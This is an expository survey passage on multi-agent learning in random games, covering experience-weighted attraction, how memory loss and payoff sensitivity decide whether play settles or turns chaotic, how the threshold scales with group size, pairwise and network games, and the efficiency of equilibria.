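Unlike agents who best-respond, most learners keep track of which actions have done well and gradually shift towards them. In experience-weighted attraction, a standard model of such learning, agents playing a random game may settle on the only stable pattern of play, settle on one of many, or never settle, depending on how their payoffs are correlated and how fast they forget. Larger groups have to forget faster to settle, and they then play almost at random.

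### Scores, forgetting and choice

Camerer and Ho, in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*, gave each agent a score, or attraction, for every action. The agent updates its scores from the payoffs it sees and turns them into probabilities for its next choice. The full model has several parameters, including one for how much weight an agent gives to what its unused actions would have earned. Studies of random games mostly use a simpler version in which those payoffs count fully. They also assume that agents play many rounds between updates, so that each action's average result equals its expected payoff. The rule then has two steps:

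Qₖ(t+1) = (1 − α) Qₖ(t) + πₖ(t)

xₖ(t) = e^(βQₖ(t)) / Σⱼ e^(βQⱼ(t))

Here Qₖ is the score of action k, πₖ is its expected payoff against the others' current mixed strategies, and xₖ is the probability of playing it. The memory loss α is the share of the old score the agent drops at each update. At α = 0 it weighs its whole history equally, and at α = 1 it uses only the latest payoffs. The second step is the softmax rule, and β is the intensity of choice. At β = 0 the agent plays every action with equal probability, and as β grows it puts more probability on the highest-scoring action.

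Suppose Row in matching pennies has α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and scores of 2 for heads and 1 for tails, so it plays heads with probability 0.62. Column plays heads with probability 0.70. Heads then earns Row 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and tails earns −0.4. Row's new scores are 0.9 × 2 + 0.4 = 2.2 and 0.9 × 1 − 0.4 = 0.5, which raise its probability of heads to 0.70. Column wins when the coins differ, so with the same α and β, its probability of heads falls from 0.70 to 0.63.

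### What α/β measures

If the expected payoffs stopped changing, each score would approach πₖ/α, the level at which forgetting cancels the new payoff. The probabilities of any two actions j and k would then satisfy

ln(xⱼ/xₖ) = (πⱼ − πₖ) / (α/β).

So α/β is the payoff advantage that makes one action e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as another. In the example it is 0.2. If Column kept playing heads 70% of the time, Row's advantage from heads would stay at 0.8, or four times α/β, and Row would end up playing heads 98% of the time.

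The same formula describes a resting point, where all the agents' strategies have stopped changing. Agents there still play their worse actions some of the time. In Nash's dilemma, for example, the second action always pays 9 more than the first, but agents with α/β = 9 would settle on playing the first 27% of the time. A resting point is therefore not generally a Nash equilibrium, and Sanders and colleagues note that it becomes one only as α goes to zero. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) calls α/β "irrationality" and shows that when it is large, two agents with two actions each end up playing both almost equally often, possibly far from any Nash equilibrium.

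However, a low α/β isn't always an advantage. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* simulated the evolution of payoff sensitivity under four learning rules that are special cases of experience-weighted attraction. Under each rule, sensitivity settled at a finite level in some games, most often those with several equilibria, where a less sensitive player can end up at the equilibrium it prefers.

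Two parameters reduce to one if the agents learn in small steps. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule shows that ln xₖ changes by βπₖ − α ln xₖ at each update, less an amount that is the same for every action. If α and β are both small, strategies change smoothly, and dividing by β gives

d(ln xₖ)/dt = πₖ − (α/β) ln xₖ − c(t),

where one unit of time is 1/β updates and c(t) keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. The first term favours actions that pay well. The second favours rarely used actions, because −ln xₖ is largest when xₖ is small, so forgetting pulls the agent back towards mixing evenly. Only the ratio α/β is left. Sanders and colleagues compare its inverse to the Reynolds number, which engineers use to estimate whether a fluid will flow smoothly or become turbulent.

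If the others mix over all their actions, an agent's expected payoff from each action is an average over Kⁿ⁻¹ combinations. These averages typically differ by only about 1/√(Kⁿ⁻¹) of the standard deviation of a single payoff, so Sanders and colleagues measure α/β in units of that difference. For two agents with 50 actions each, the unit is about a seventh of a payoff's standard deviation. The figures below use the same unit unless they are given in actual payoffs.

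### Two agents with many actions

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two agents with 50 actions each and payoff correlations from −1 to 0. The agents' strategies came to rest when they forgot past payoffs quickly, but usually cycled or became chaotic when they had long memories. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points soon lead to quite different behaviour, so long-range prediction fails even though the learning rule contains no randomness. The published version, Galla and Farmer (2013), describes a third regime when memory is long and payoffs are positively correlated. It has a "huge multiplicity" of stable resting points, and the starting strategies determine which one the agents reach.

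Galla and Farmer measured how severe the chaos was by its dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the motion. A cycle has dimension 1, and these games have 98 free probabilities. In the highest-dimensional example they show, players chose an action often in short bursts and then almost never, with its probability falling as low as 10⁻⁷².

They argue that the dimension determines whether a cleverer agent could do better. If it is low, an observer can predict what comes next from similar moments in the past. If it is high, similar moments are too rare to find in any realistic amount of data. They therefore conjecture that some games can't be learned by any rule that relies on past data. The conjecture doesn't cover an agent that knows the others' payoffs and learning rules, since it could calculate their next few moves directly.

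Two agents settle most easily when their interests are completely opposed. In the small-step limit with many actions, they settle in a zero-sum game if they forget past payoffs at all. As ρ rises from −1 to 0, the lowest α/β at which they settle rises from 0 to 1.65. Best-responding agents nearly always cycle in large zero-sum games because these games rarely have a pure equilibrium, but gradual learners can settle on a mixed strategy. The highest-dimensional chaos appeared at a correlation of about −0.6 with very long memory, and Galla and Farmer say they don't know why.

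Galla and Farmer cite pooled data from experiments on people that suggest an α/β of about 0.03, which would put human learning in or near the chaotic region unless the game is close to zero-sum. They warn that the figure varies considerably between games and comes from games with few actions. It also depends on the size of the payoffs, so it doesn't carry over directly to a random game.

### How an agent's own play comes back to it

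The three regimes follow from how the other agents respond to a change in one agent's play. If Row starts to use one action more often, Column shifts towards its best replies to that action. When payoffs are negatively correlated, those replies tend to be bad for Row, so Row's payoff from the action falls and Row uses it less, which damps the original change. When payoffs are positively correlated, the replies tend to be good for Row, so Row's payoff from the action rises, and Row becomes committed to the action and Column to its replies.

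With long memories, this reinforcement can lock the agents into many different combinations of actions, which is why there are many resting points. When payoffs are independent, the others' responses neither damp nor reinforce a change on average. Only forgetting then damps disturbances, so the agents need more of it than in a zero-sum game.

### Simulations with up to five agents

Sanders and colleagues extended the model to n agents, using the competition parameter Γ = (n−1)ρ. They simulated games with two, three, four and five agents, who had 50, 12, 6 and 4 actions each, respectively. Each game has between 5,000 and 5,200 payoffs, which the researchers describe as roughly the limit of what they could compute. For each setting of Γ and α, they started the agents from 500 random sets of strategies, with β fixed at 0.05.

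Each run lasted up to 500,000 steps. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers checked how the strategies were changing. They counted a run as a resting point if each probability had varied by less than 1%, as a cycle if the strategies were repeating to within 0.1%, and as chaos otherwise. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time before suddenly coming to rest, so this method can mislabel a run that would have settled later.

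Four runs with three agents and 20 actions per agent show how play changed with α/β when Γ was −0.5, a correlation of −0.25. When α/β was 2, the agents settled quickly. At 0.76 they followed a long, complicated cycle, and at 0.74 their play was mildly chaotic. At 0.2 the chaos was high-dimensional, and the probability of a single action could vary by a factor of 10²⁰.

The region without a single stable resting point grew with each added agent. The change was most striking in zero-sum games, where two agents need only a little forgetting to settle, but three or more need a definite minimum that rises with the number of agents.

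### Why the threshold grows like √n

Games with many agents and many actions have too many payoffs to simulate, so Sanders and colleagues used a method from the physics of disordered materials. They averaged the learning process over all possible draws of the payoffs and let K go to infinity. The probability of every action then follows the same random equation, which combines a random payoff, the effect of forgetting, and a feedback term proportional to Γ for how the agent's own play affects it through the other agents' responses. The random payoff depends on how the others play, and they follow the same equation, so the statistics of the random payoff must match those of the solution. The researchers looked for a solution that doesn't change over time and then worked out when small disturbances to it die away. Like Berg and Weigt's count, this calculation uses physicists' methods and is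 not a proof.

With independent payoffs (Γ = 0) the feedback term disappears and the threshold takes only a few lines. Let q measure how concentrated each agent's play is. It is K times the sum of the agent's squared probabilities, so it equals 1 for even mixing and K for a single action. When the others concentrate their play, an agent's expected payoffs differ more from action to action, and their variance is qⁿ⁻¹. At a resting point, log-probabilities are payoffs divided by α/β, so their variance is qⁿ⁻¹/(α/β)². Because the payoffs are normally distributed, this variance also equals ln q. Hence

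ln q = qⁿ⁻¹ / (α/β)².

If we write u for qⁿ⁻¹, this becomes (α/β)² = (n−1) · u/ln u. For u above 1, the lowest possible value of u/ln u is e, which it reaches at u = e. There is therefore no resting point of this kind unless

α/β ≥ √(e(n−1)).

Below that level, uneven play by some agents makes payoffs more unequal for the others. This makes the others' play more uneven in turn, and the process never balances. The factor n−1 appears because each agent is affected by changes in the play of n−1 others.

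The threshold is 1.65 for two agents, 4.9 for ten and 52 for a thousand. The formula also implies that, at the threshold, the standard deviation of the log-probabilities agents assign to their actions is 1/√(n−1).

| At the threshold, independent payoffs | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α/β | 1.65 | 4.9 | 16 | 52 |
| Use of an action that pays one standard deviation above average, relative to an average action | 2.7 times | 1.4 times | 1.11 times | 1.03 times |
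| Share of the best action's advantage that an agent with 100 actions obtains | 40% | 13% | 4% | 1.3% |

The last row compares an agent's gain over choosing at random with the gain it would get by always playing its best action. In a group of a thousand, agents whose play settles get almost none of the gain available from the best action. If they forget faster than the threshold requires, their play is even closer to random. So when play is stable in a large group with independent payoffs, the agents have hardly learned anything.

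Clashing interests do little to change this when there are many agents. In a zero-sum game with many agents, any two agents' payoffs are almost uncorrelated, so the damping that helps two opposed agents settle is very weak. Sanders and colleagues show that for large n the threshold is close to √(e(n−1)) for every Γ between −1 and 0. On a chart of α/β against Γ, the unstable region between those two values is therefore nearly a rectangle, and its area also grows like √(e(n−1)). They conclude that in the limit of many agents with negatively correlated payoffs, play never settles, however large α/β is.

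The prediction matched the simulations well for two agents with 50 actions each. For five agents with four actions each, the predicted threshold was consistently too high, so agents with few actions settled more readily than the theory implies. The theory also takes the limit of many actions before the limit of many agents, so it doesn't directly cover large populations of agents with only a few actions each. Separate work addresses that case for agents who have two actions and interact in pairs.

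### Volatile play and many resting points

When payoffs clash, most play that doesn't settle is chaotic, and cycles appear in a narrow band near the threshold. The agents' total payoff alternates between calm periods and periods of large swings. Sanders and colleagues found that this pattern is stronger with three or more agents than with two, and they conjecture that it arises because actions fall out of use for long stretches and then return. The total payoff can't vary in an exactly zero-sum game, so these swings can occur only when the agents' payoffs are not perfectly opposed.

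Galla and Farmer note that financial markets also alternate between calm and turbulent periods, and suggest that this may be a general property of complicated games. Sanders and colleagues find, however, that very large swings are much rarer in their model than in markets. They suggest that traders differ in how fast they forget, whereas their simulated agents all forget at the same rate.

Permanent chaos was rare in the simulations with positively correlated payoffs. With long memories and weak correlation, the agents often cycled. With stronger correlation, they settled at different points depending on where they started. The researchers drew 20 games for each setting and ran each from 100 starting points. Adding agents widened the range of settings with many resting points. More agents therefore make the result harder to predict on both sides of Γ = 0, because agents whose interests clash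 keep changing what they do, while agents whose interests agree settle at a point that depends on where they started.

Agents whose payoffs agree only weakly can look as if they are in conflict for a long time. In one run with three agents, Γ = 0.1 and α/β = 0.2, play appeared chaotic before it suddenly settled. An observer who watched only the early part could not have told that it would settle.

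The averaging method stops working when Γ is above 0, because the benefit from reinforcement then grows in proportion to how often an agent uses an action, while the effect of forgetting grows only with the logarithm of that frequency. The equation for a resting point can therefore have two solutions, or none, for the same random payoff. All the evidence on positive correlation in many-agent games thus comes from simulations with at most five agents, where Γ can't exceed 4. In large groups, even a modest payoff correlation gives a much higher Γ.

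### Payoff units and group size

The √n law depends on measuring α/β in units that shrink as agents join. If α/β stays at 1 in those units, agents respond to ever smaller differences in actual payoff as their number grows. For ten agents with ten actions each, the unit is about 0.00003 of a payoff's standard deviation.

Suppose instead that every agent has ten actions and an α/β of 0.1 standard deviations of actual payoff, whatever the size of the group. In the shrinking units, this is 0.32 for two agents, 1 for three and 3.2 for four. With independent payoffs, the corresponding thresholds are 1.65, 2.3 and 2.9. By the large-K formula, two or three such agents would not settle, but four or more would if they started from nearly even mixing. The others' random choices would average out the payoff differences between an agent's own actions, so it would have little reason to prefer any of them.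 If some of the agents already had fixed habits, the payoff differences would be larger and the calculation would no longer apply.

So adding agents can make play less stable if the agents become more sensitive to payoffs as the group grows, or more random if they don't. Sanders and colleagues chose their scaling because learning would otherwise be trivial in large games, which is reasonable for studying learning but isn't evidence about real agents.

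Such sensitivity also requires a lot of information. To detect differences of 0.00003 standard deviations from experience alone, an agent in the ten-agent game would need on the order of a billion rounds between updates, roughly the number of combinations of the others' actions. An agent that knew the game and the others' strategies could calculate its expected payoffs instead, but AI agents working for different people usually don't have this information. Learning from fewer rounds would add noise. Sanders and colleagues expect noise to make unsettled play more common, although Galla and Farmer found no dramatic difference between learning with and without noise for two agents.

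### When agents learn in large steps

The ratio α/β determines where the resting points are, but whether agents reach them also depends on how far they move at each update. Matching pennies shows this exactly. Its only resting point is the even mixture, and agents who start near it return to it if

β² < 2α − α².

With the values in the earlier example, α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the condition fails because the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.19. Each agent overreacts to the other's last change, and their strategies spiral away from the even mixture. If we divide both parameters by ten, α/β is still 0.2, but the condition holds easily and the agents settle. Faster forgetting also works at β = 0.5, where raising α to 0.2 is enough, but no amount of forgetting is enough if β is above 1.

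Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues found that play can be chaotic even with two agents and two actions. The published version of that study, *Towards a taxonomy* (2021), reports that cycles and chaos may be more likely with longer memory in some cases and with shorter memory in others. A large α/β therefore reliably indicates stability only when the steps are small.

Large steps can also destabilise learning among agents whose interests agree. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) studies a large, diverse population with strongly aligned interests in congestion games, where agents share resources such as roads and each resource gets worse as more agents use it. These games have a potential, so agents who best-respond one at a time always reach an equilibrium. But if everyone learns at once and reacts strongly, too many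 agents move to the road that was quiet last time, and it becomes crowded. The paper proves that play can then become chaotic and leave every agent worse off than at the equilibrium that is best for the group. An earlier paper, *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022), shows that forgetting can prevent this chaos in games with two resources.

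## Learning in large populations that interact in pairs

Games played in pairs cover large populations whose members have only a few actions each, a case the √n threshold leaves out. If the agents' effects on one another are mutual, learners with long memories settle on a fairly good outcome, although nobody can predict which agents will do well. If the effects are not mutual, these learners keep changing their actions. Agents who forget fast enough end up choosing at random.

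### Three agents who cannot all be satisfied

Garnier-Brun and colleagues named their pairwise game the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game, after a model of disordered magnets. As before, agent i plays Sᵢ = ±1 and receives Sᵢ Σⱼ JᵢⱼSⱼ, and η is the reciprocity. Each agent plays the same action against everyone, so it can match one partner and differ from another only if those two partners play different actions.

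Suppose A, B and C each run their jobs on one of two servers, and any two that share a server slow each other down equally. Then Jᵢⱼ = −1 for every pair, and an agent gets −1 for each agent it shares a server with and 1 for each agent on the other server. If all three start on the same server, each gets −2. The first to leave gets 2 and raises the others to 0. After that nobody can gain by moving, because the agent that left would drop back to −2 and either of the others would still get 0.

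With three agents and only two servers, some pair always has to share. The three payoffs add up to 2, although they would add up to 6 if every pair could use different servers. Which agent gets a payoff of 2 depends only on who moved first.

These clashes occur throughout a large random game. If the coefficients have variance 1/n, an agent's payoff at a random profile has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. A hundred agents with fully reciprocal effects would average a payoff of about 8 if every pair could get the outcome it prefers, but the best average they can achieve is about 1.5.

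### From mutual to opposed effects

In the main simulations, each agent averages the past payoffs of each action, giving recent rounds more weight, and always chooses the action with the higher average. All agents update at the same time. The table shows how agents with long memories behave in groups of up to a few hundred. The boundaries are approximate, and the last row assumes that agents occasionally choose the action with the lower average.

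| Reciprocity η | Behaviour of agents with long memories |
|---|---|
| 0.4 to 1 | They usually settle on one of many pure equilibria, less often as η falls |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | Their choices mostly change chaotically |
| −1 to −0.4 | They go round in quasi-cycles, which nearly repeat |
| −1 (zero-sum), with a little noise | They play each action half the time |

The number of pure equilibria explains much of this pattern. Switching actions flips the sign of an agent's payoff, so nobody's payoff can be negative at a pure equilibrium. At η = −1, the payoffs always add to zero, so at a pure equilibrium they would all have to be zero, which has probability zero in a random game. At η = 0, each agent's coefficients are independent of everyone else's, so the expected number of pure equilibria is 1, as it is with independent payoffs.

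For positive η, the expected number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of agents, n. A formula that Garnier-Brun and colleagues take from earlier work gives growth of roughly e^(0.12n) at η = 0.5 and e^(0.2n) at η = 1, or about 200,000 and 450 million equilibria for a hundred agents.

Agents may still fail to reach one of these equilibria. Unless the effects are fully reciprocal, the time they need appears to grow exponentially with n, so the chaotic region widens as the population grows. In very large populations, play drifts away from any earlier pattern when η is below about 0.8. Smaller groups can settle at lower values of η, and some simulated groups of 128 agents did so even at η = 0.

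When agents respond only to the last round, about half of them switch actions every round, in step with one another, even if their effects on each other are fully reciprocal. As in the congestion games, they all react at once to choices that many of the others are about to abandon. Responding to an average over many rounds smooths out these swings.

In the quasi-cycles at negative η, the period grows only as 1/√α, where α is the memory loss. If agents remember a hundred times as many rounds, each cycle therefore takes about ten times as long. Except at η = −1, agents in these cycles earn a positive payoff on average, although some are losing at any given moment. This is more than they would earn at equilibrium, because a very large game of this kind has only one equilibrium, where everyone plays both actions equally often and earns zero on average.

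### What learners earn when effects are mutual

Garnier-Brun and colleagues compare three average payoffs in large, fully reciprocal games, where random play earns 0:

| Outcome at η = 1 | Average payoff | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible profile | 1.53 | 100% |
| Where learners with long memories settle | 1.40 | 92% |
| Typical pure equilibrium | 1.01 | 66% |

The optimum comes from an exact result on disordered magnets, and the learners' figure is an extrapolation from simulations to very large n. Learners do much better than they would at a random equilibrium because learning tends to lead them to the better ones. They still fall short of the optimum. Finding it would take a central planner who knew every coefficient and had computing time that grows exponentially with n.

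A little randomness raises the average payoff because agents who sometimes deviate from their records can leave a poor equilibrium for a better one. Agents who always follow their records get stuck at the first equilibrium they reach, but too much randomness destroys coordination.

Agents' payoffs also vary around this average. Everyone's payoff is positive at these equilibria, but about 0.8% of agents get less than 0.1, compared with about 0.3% at the optimum. These agents are nearly indifferent between their actions, so a small disturbance can make them switch, and each switch changes every other agent's payoff.

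### Why nobody can predict who does well

Garnier-Brun and colleagues tested whether the same agents always come out ahead by running the same fully reciprocal games from different starting points and comparing the agents' final payoffs. The correlation between payoffs in two runs fell towards zero as the population size n grew, roughly as n^(−0.85), or about sevenfold for every tenfold increase in n. In a large population, an agent's success in one run is therefore almost useless for predicting its success in another.

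The server example shows the reason on a small scale. Very many equilibria have similar average payoffs, but each favours different agents, and early moves determine which one the population reaches. Knowing all the coefficients would help only someone who also knew the starting point and could follow every step.

Even that calculation would need extremely accurate coefficients. Drawing on results for magnets, the researchers conjecture that changing every coefficient by a small fraction δ makes the final payoffs unrelated to those before the change once n is well above 1/δ³. For a 10% change, that means well above a thousand agents.

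The winners also change over time if agents choose with some randomness. The population stays near one arrangement for a long while, then moves to a completely different one without any outside change. These calm periods grow longer as the game goes on, and an observer could easily mistake one for a permanent equilibrium.

Some of this unpredictability arises because every agent has about the same total influence and exposure, so none has an advantage before play begins. Winners would be more predictable if some agents were much more powerful than others. A shared incentive also makes the outcome more predictable. Suppose every agent earns an extra J₀ times the average action of the population, so that everyone gains from doing what most others do. In fully reciprocal games, this has no effect on the average action while J₀ is below 1. Above 1, most agents begin to favour the same action,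 and when J₀ is large they all quickly agree. The extra effect is small for each pair, but it adds up across the population because it pushes in the same direction for every pair.

Bouchaud, one of the game's inventors, argues in his review *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) that large interacting systems generally behave this way. He also stresses that models like this one are plausible scenarios that no data yet clearly confirm.

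### How much forgetting stops the movement

Chan and Galla worked out when learning has a single stable resting point in these games. If neither action has a built-in advantage for any agent, that point is even mixing, and it becomes unstable when

α/β < (1 + η)σ/2.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the difference between an agent's two payoffs when everyone else's action is fixed at random. The threshold is σ when effects are fully reciprocal, σ/2 when they are unrelated and zero when they are exactly opposed.

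The formula follows from a short calculation. Let mᵢ be the probability that agent i plays its first action minus the probability that it plays its second, so that mᵢ = 0 means even mixing. Close to even mixing, and with small learning steps,

dmᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼmⱼ − 2(α/β)mᵢ,

where Aᵢⱼ = 2Jᵢⱼ is what agent i gains by matching j instead of doing the opposite. The sum describes how the agents respond to one another's leanings, and the last term is the pull of forgetting. Random-matrix theory gives the fastest rate at which the responses can amplify a small disturbance, which is (1 + η)σ when n is large. Forgetting wins if 2α/β is larger than that.

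The number of agents affects the threshold only through σ. If each new partner adds an effect of the same typical size, σ and the threshold both grow like √(n−1), as the threshold does in games with many actions. If the effects shrink so that σ stays constant, a population of a million needs no more forgetting than one of a thousand.

Stability in this sense is not desirable, because agents that mix evenly have learned nothing and earn zero on average. When effects are mutual, agents can coordinate only below the threshold, and those that earn the payoff of 1.40 are far below it.

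Chan and Galla tested the formula with populations of 100 agents. For each setting, they drew 20 games and ran each one from 40 starting points for up to 50,000 steps. Above the threshold, nearly all runs of a game ended at the same resting point. Below it, runs mostly ended at different resting points if η was positive and mostly never settled if η was negative. At η = −0.5, for example, the threshold for α/β is 0.25σ. In one such game, agents settled into even mixing at α/β = 0.3σ but kept fluctuating at 0.1σ.

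### Agents with preferences of their own

Real agents usually have reasons to prefer one action whatever the others do. When Chan and Galla gave each agent a random bias towards one of its actions, learning became stable over a wider range of settings. With biases half as large as σ, a population settled at α/β = 0.2σ but fluctuated at 0.05σ. Without biases, the formula gives a stability threshold of 0.25σ for that game.

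Biases help stabilise the population because an agent that plays one action nearly all the time barely reacts when its payoffs change, so it passes on little of a disturbance. At the resting point, each agent favours one of its actions, which is more informative than even mixing. When biases are strong, the population is stable because its members hardly respond to one another.

In another version of the game, some agents can abstain. Each of these agents has a single action and decides every round whether to use it, at a fixed cost. The rest always take part, so they act as a constant background. Raising the cost makes play more stable because the agents that can abstain take part less often.

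In simulations with η = −0.5 and α/β = 0.01σ, replacing a few of the constant agents with optional ones made play less stable, because more agents were reacting to events. But at moderate costs, play became stable again when almost all the agents were optional. The optional agents then took part less often, perhaps because there were fewer constant agents to profit from.

### Why long memory seems both to help and to hurt

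Garnier-Brun and colleagues conclude that long memory helps agents learn, whereas Chan and Galla find that it makes learning unstable. The results differ because the agents average past payoffs in the first paper and add them up in the second.

Suppose one action always pays 0.5 more than the other. An agent that averages payoffs ends with a score difference of 0.5, whatever its memory loss α. If its intensity of choice β is 1, it plays the better action e^0.5, or about 1.6, times as often as the other. An agent that adds payoffs up ends with a difference of 0.5/α, which is 5 at α = 0.1 and 50 at α = 0.01. If its β is 0.1, it plays the better action about 1.6 times as often as the other at α = 0.1 and about 148 times as often at α = 0.01.

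A longer memory therefore makes an agent that adds up payoffs react more strongly to payoff differences. If the agent averages payoffs instead, a longer memory leads to smaller steps and better estimates but doesn't change its sensitivity to those differences, so the quantity that corresponds to α/β is 1/β. After this conversion, the two papers give the same threshold for even mixing.

The agents in the main simulations by Garnier-Brun and colleagues always choose the action with the better record, so their sensitivity is already at its maximum and longer memory can only reduce overreaction. Chan and Galla derive their formula for very small steps, where overreaction has already disappeared, so longer memory affects only sensitivity. In a real learning system, longer memory could have either effect, depending on whether the system also becomes more decisive as its evidence accumulates.

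### Why zero-sum play settles here

The threshold at η = −1 is zero, so with small enough steps any forgetting makes zero-sum play settle. In the many-action games of Sanders and colleagues, zero-sum play among three or more agents settles only if forgetting exceeds a positive threshold, which grows like √n. Yet the correlation between payoffs at a given profile is −1/(n−1) in both kinds of game.

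The explanation lies in how two agents affect each other's incentives. In a pairwise game with η = −1, whatever i gains from j's choice, j loses to i. Multiplying the equation above by mᵢ and adding over all agents gives

d/dt (½ Σᵢ mᵢ²) = Σᵢ Σⱼ mᵢAᵢⱼmⱼ − 2(α/β) Σᵢ mᵢ².

Since Aᵢⱼ = −Aⱼᵢ, the two terms for each pair cancel in the double sum. The total distance from even mixing can then only shrink, for any number of agents.

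In a zero-sum game where each agent's payoff depends jointly on every agent's action, only the total payoff has to be zero, so two agents' effects on each other need not be opposite. Averaged over the other agents' possible actions, the correlation between i's effect on j and j's effect on i equals the payoff correlation ρ. For a hundred agents, this is about −0.01, compared with −1 in the pairwise game. A large zero-sum game with joint payoffs therefore has almost no reciprocity, positive or negative, and its agents need about as much forgetting as they would with independent payoffs.

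Learning is much harder to stabilise when agents are opposed only through a shared total than when they are opposed one to one. A thousand agents who make separate bets against each other are opposed one to one, whereas a thousand who compete for shares of one budget are closer to the harder case.

### When only the neighbours count

So far every agent has interacted with every other. In *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) instead put agents on a network, where each link is a two-agent game with any number of actions. The agents use Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that here amounts to averaging past payoffs. Its exploration rate, which sets how often agents try actions that look worse, plays the role of α/β.

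They prove that, with small learning steps, play converges to a single resting point from any start if every agent has

α/β > δd,

where d is the agent's number of neighbours and δ is the most that one neighbour's switch can change the payoff of any of its actions. The total number of agents does not appear. An agent in a ring has two neighbours whether the ring has ten members or ten thousand, so the same exploration is always enough. If everyone interacts with everyone, d is n−1 and the requirement grows with the population.

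A related condition accounts for how closely the payoffs of two linked agents agree. It uses I, the largest matrix norm on any link of the sum of the two agents' payoff tables, added outcome by outcome. Learning converges if α/β is greater than I/2 times the largest number of neighbours any agent has. If every pair is zero-sum, I is zero and any exploration is enough, which agrees with the stability formula at η = −1.

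Hussain and colleagues tested this on a three-action game in which two agents using fictitious play never settle. Here I is 2, so the guarantee requires α/β above 2 in a ring and above 14 when 15 agents all interact. In simulations, the exploration agents actually needed stayed the same as the ring grew, but rose in proportion to n when everyone was connected. In a star, where one central agent links to all the others, the amount needed fell in between. If every linked pair plays the same game, a sharper version of the theorem replaces the number of neighbours with the network's largest eigenvalue, which is only √14, or about 3.7, for a star of 15.

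These conditions are sufficient, but agents often need far less exploration than they require. For 100 agents who all interact through unrelated random effects, the guarantee based on I requires roughly fifty times as much exploration as the formula of Chan and Galla. The gap arises because the guarantee must hold for every game, including those where all the effects push in the same direction, whereas random effects mostly cancel.

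Exploration also lowers agents' payoffs, because they keep playing actions they know to be worse. The results of Hussain and colleagues imply that an agent at the resting point could gain up to 0.28 times α/β by switching to its best action if it has two actions, and up to 0.46 times α/β if it has three. They therefore propose starting with enough exploration to guarantee convergence, then lowering it in stages for the agent furthest from its best payoff. A central coordinator has to manage this process and stop lowering exploration when play no longer settles.

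These examples use very regular networks. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extends the results to networks in which each pair of agents is linked with probability p. The exploration needed then depends mainly on the expected number of neighbours, p(n−1), and the number of agents, n, matters separately only through a logarithm. This logarithmic correction is still large for modest networks. With 200 agents and p = 5%, an agent has about ten neighbours on average, but the bound that holds with 95% probability is about 29. If every agent were linked to every other, the figure would be 199.

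In simulations of a variant of rock-paper-scissors, an exploration rate below 2 was enough for learning to settle with more than 150 agents at p = 5%, but at p = 75% learning could fail with as few as 25. When some communities in the population had denser links than others, agents in the sparser communities settled more easily. A designer who can limit which agents interact, for instance by shortening the communication range of a robot swarm, can therefore make learning more stable without making the agents act more randomly.

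The theorems for random networks assume that every linked pair plays the same game, which fits poorly with a population of agents with varied objectives. Leonte and colleagues also simulated games whose payoffs differed from pair to pair, and found the same trend with more variation between runs.

Sparse networks looked much worse when judged by whether a pure equilibrium exists, because one pair playing matching pennies was enough to rule it out. Learners who explore can still converge, because that pair can mix its actions while its neighbours adapt to the pair's average play.

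## How good the stable outcomes are

Agents at a pure equilibrium may all be doing badly. In random games, a typical equilibrium gives agents higher payoffs than random play, but often much lower payoffs than the best outcome. When the agents' payoffs are positively correlated, the gap between the best and worst equilibria widens, so it matters more which one the agents reach and whether they all aim for the same one.

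### Measuring the loss

An outcome is Pareto-inefficient if some other outcome would make at least one agent better off and nobody worse off. Otherwise it is Pareto-optimal. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of an inefficient equilibrium, and *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* gives its usual payoffs:

| | Column: cooperate | Column: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Row: cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
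| Row: defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in Nash's example, defecting always gives a player a higher payoff, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It is also the only Pareto-inefficient outcome of the four.

Two ratios measure how much the agents lose in total. The price of anarchy is the highest average payoff at any action profile divided by the average payoff at the worst equilibrium. The price of stability is the same highest average divided by the average payoff at the best equilibrium. Both are 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. In the choice between two technical standards, where the equilibria give each agent 2 or 1, the price of anarchy is 2 and the price of stability is 1, because the agents lose only if they settle on the worse standard.

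Even the best equilibrium can be much worse than an unstable outcome. *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games* (2024) describes a small game with two equilibria, with payoffs (1, 2) and (3, 1), and an unstable outcome with payoffs (100, 100). The price of stability, which is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total in the best equilibrium, is 200/4 = 50. Such ratios make sense only for positive payoffs, and they change if we add a constant to every payoff, so comparisons between games need a common scale.

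### How often everyone could do better

Taylor (2010), in *How Often Should One Cooperate?*, presents a formula that J. E. Cohen published in 1998 for the probability that a pure equilibrium is Pareto-optimal when payoffs are independent. Only the ranking of payoffs matters, so we can take them to be uniform between 0 and 1. At an equilibrium, agent i's payoff xᵢ is the highest of K draws. A profile one switch away can't be better for everyone, because the agent that switched is worse off. That leaves

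M = Kⁿ − n(K−1) − 1

other profiles. Each of them is better for agent i with probability 1 − xᵢ, and better for everyone with the product of these probabilities. The equilibrium is therefore Pareto-optimal with probability

E[(1 − (1−x₁)(1−x₂)…(1−xₙ))ᴹ],

where E averages over the xᵢ. With two agents and two actions each, M is 1 and each 1 − xᵢ averages 1/3, so the probability is 1 − 1/9, or 8/9.

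Taylor also gives the probability that an equilibrium is Pareto-optimal in two-agent games with opposed or identical interests. In a zero-sum game every outcome is Pareto-optimal, since one agent can gain only if the other loses. In a common-interest game only the best outcome is Pareto-optimal, and an equilibrium is that outcome with probability (2K−1)/K².

| Probability that a pure equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, two agents | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 10 | K very large |
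|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
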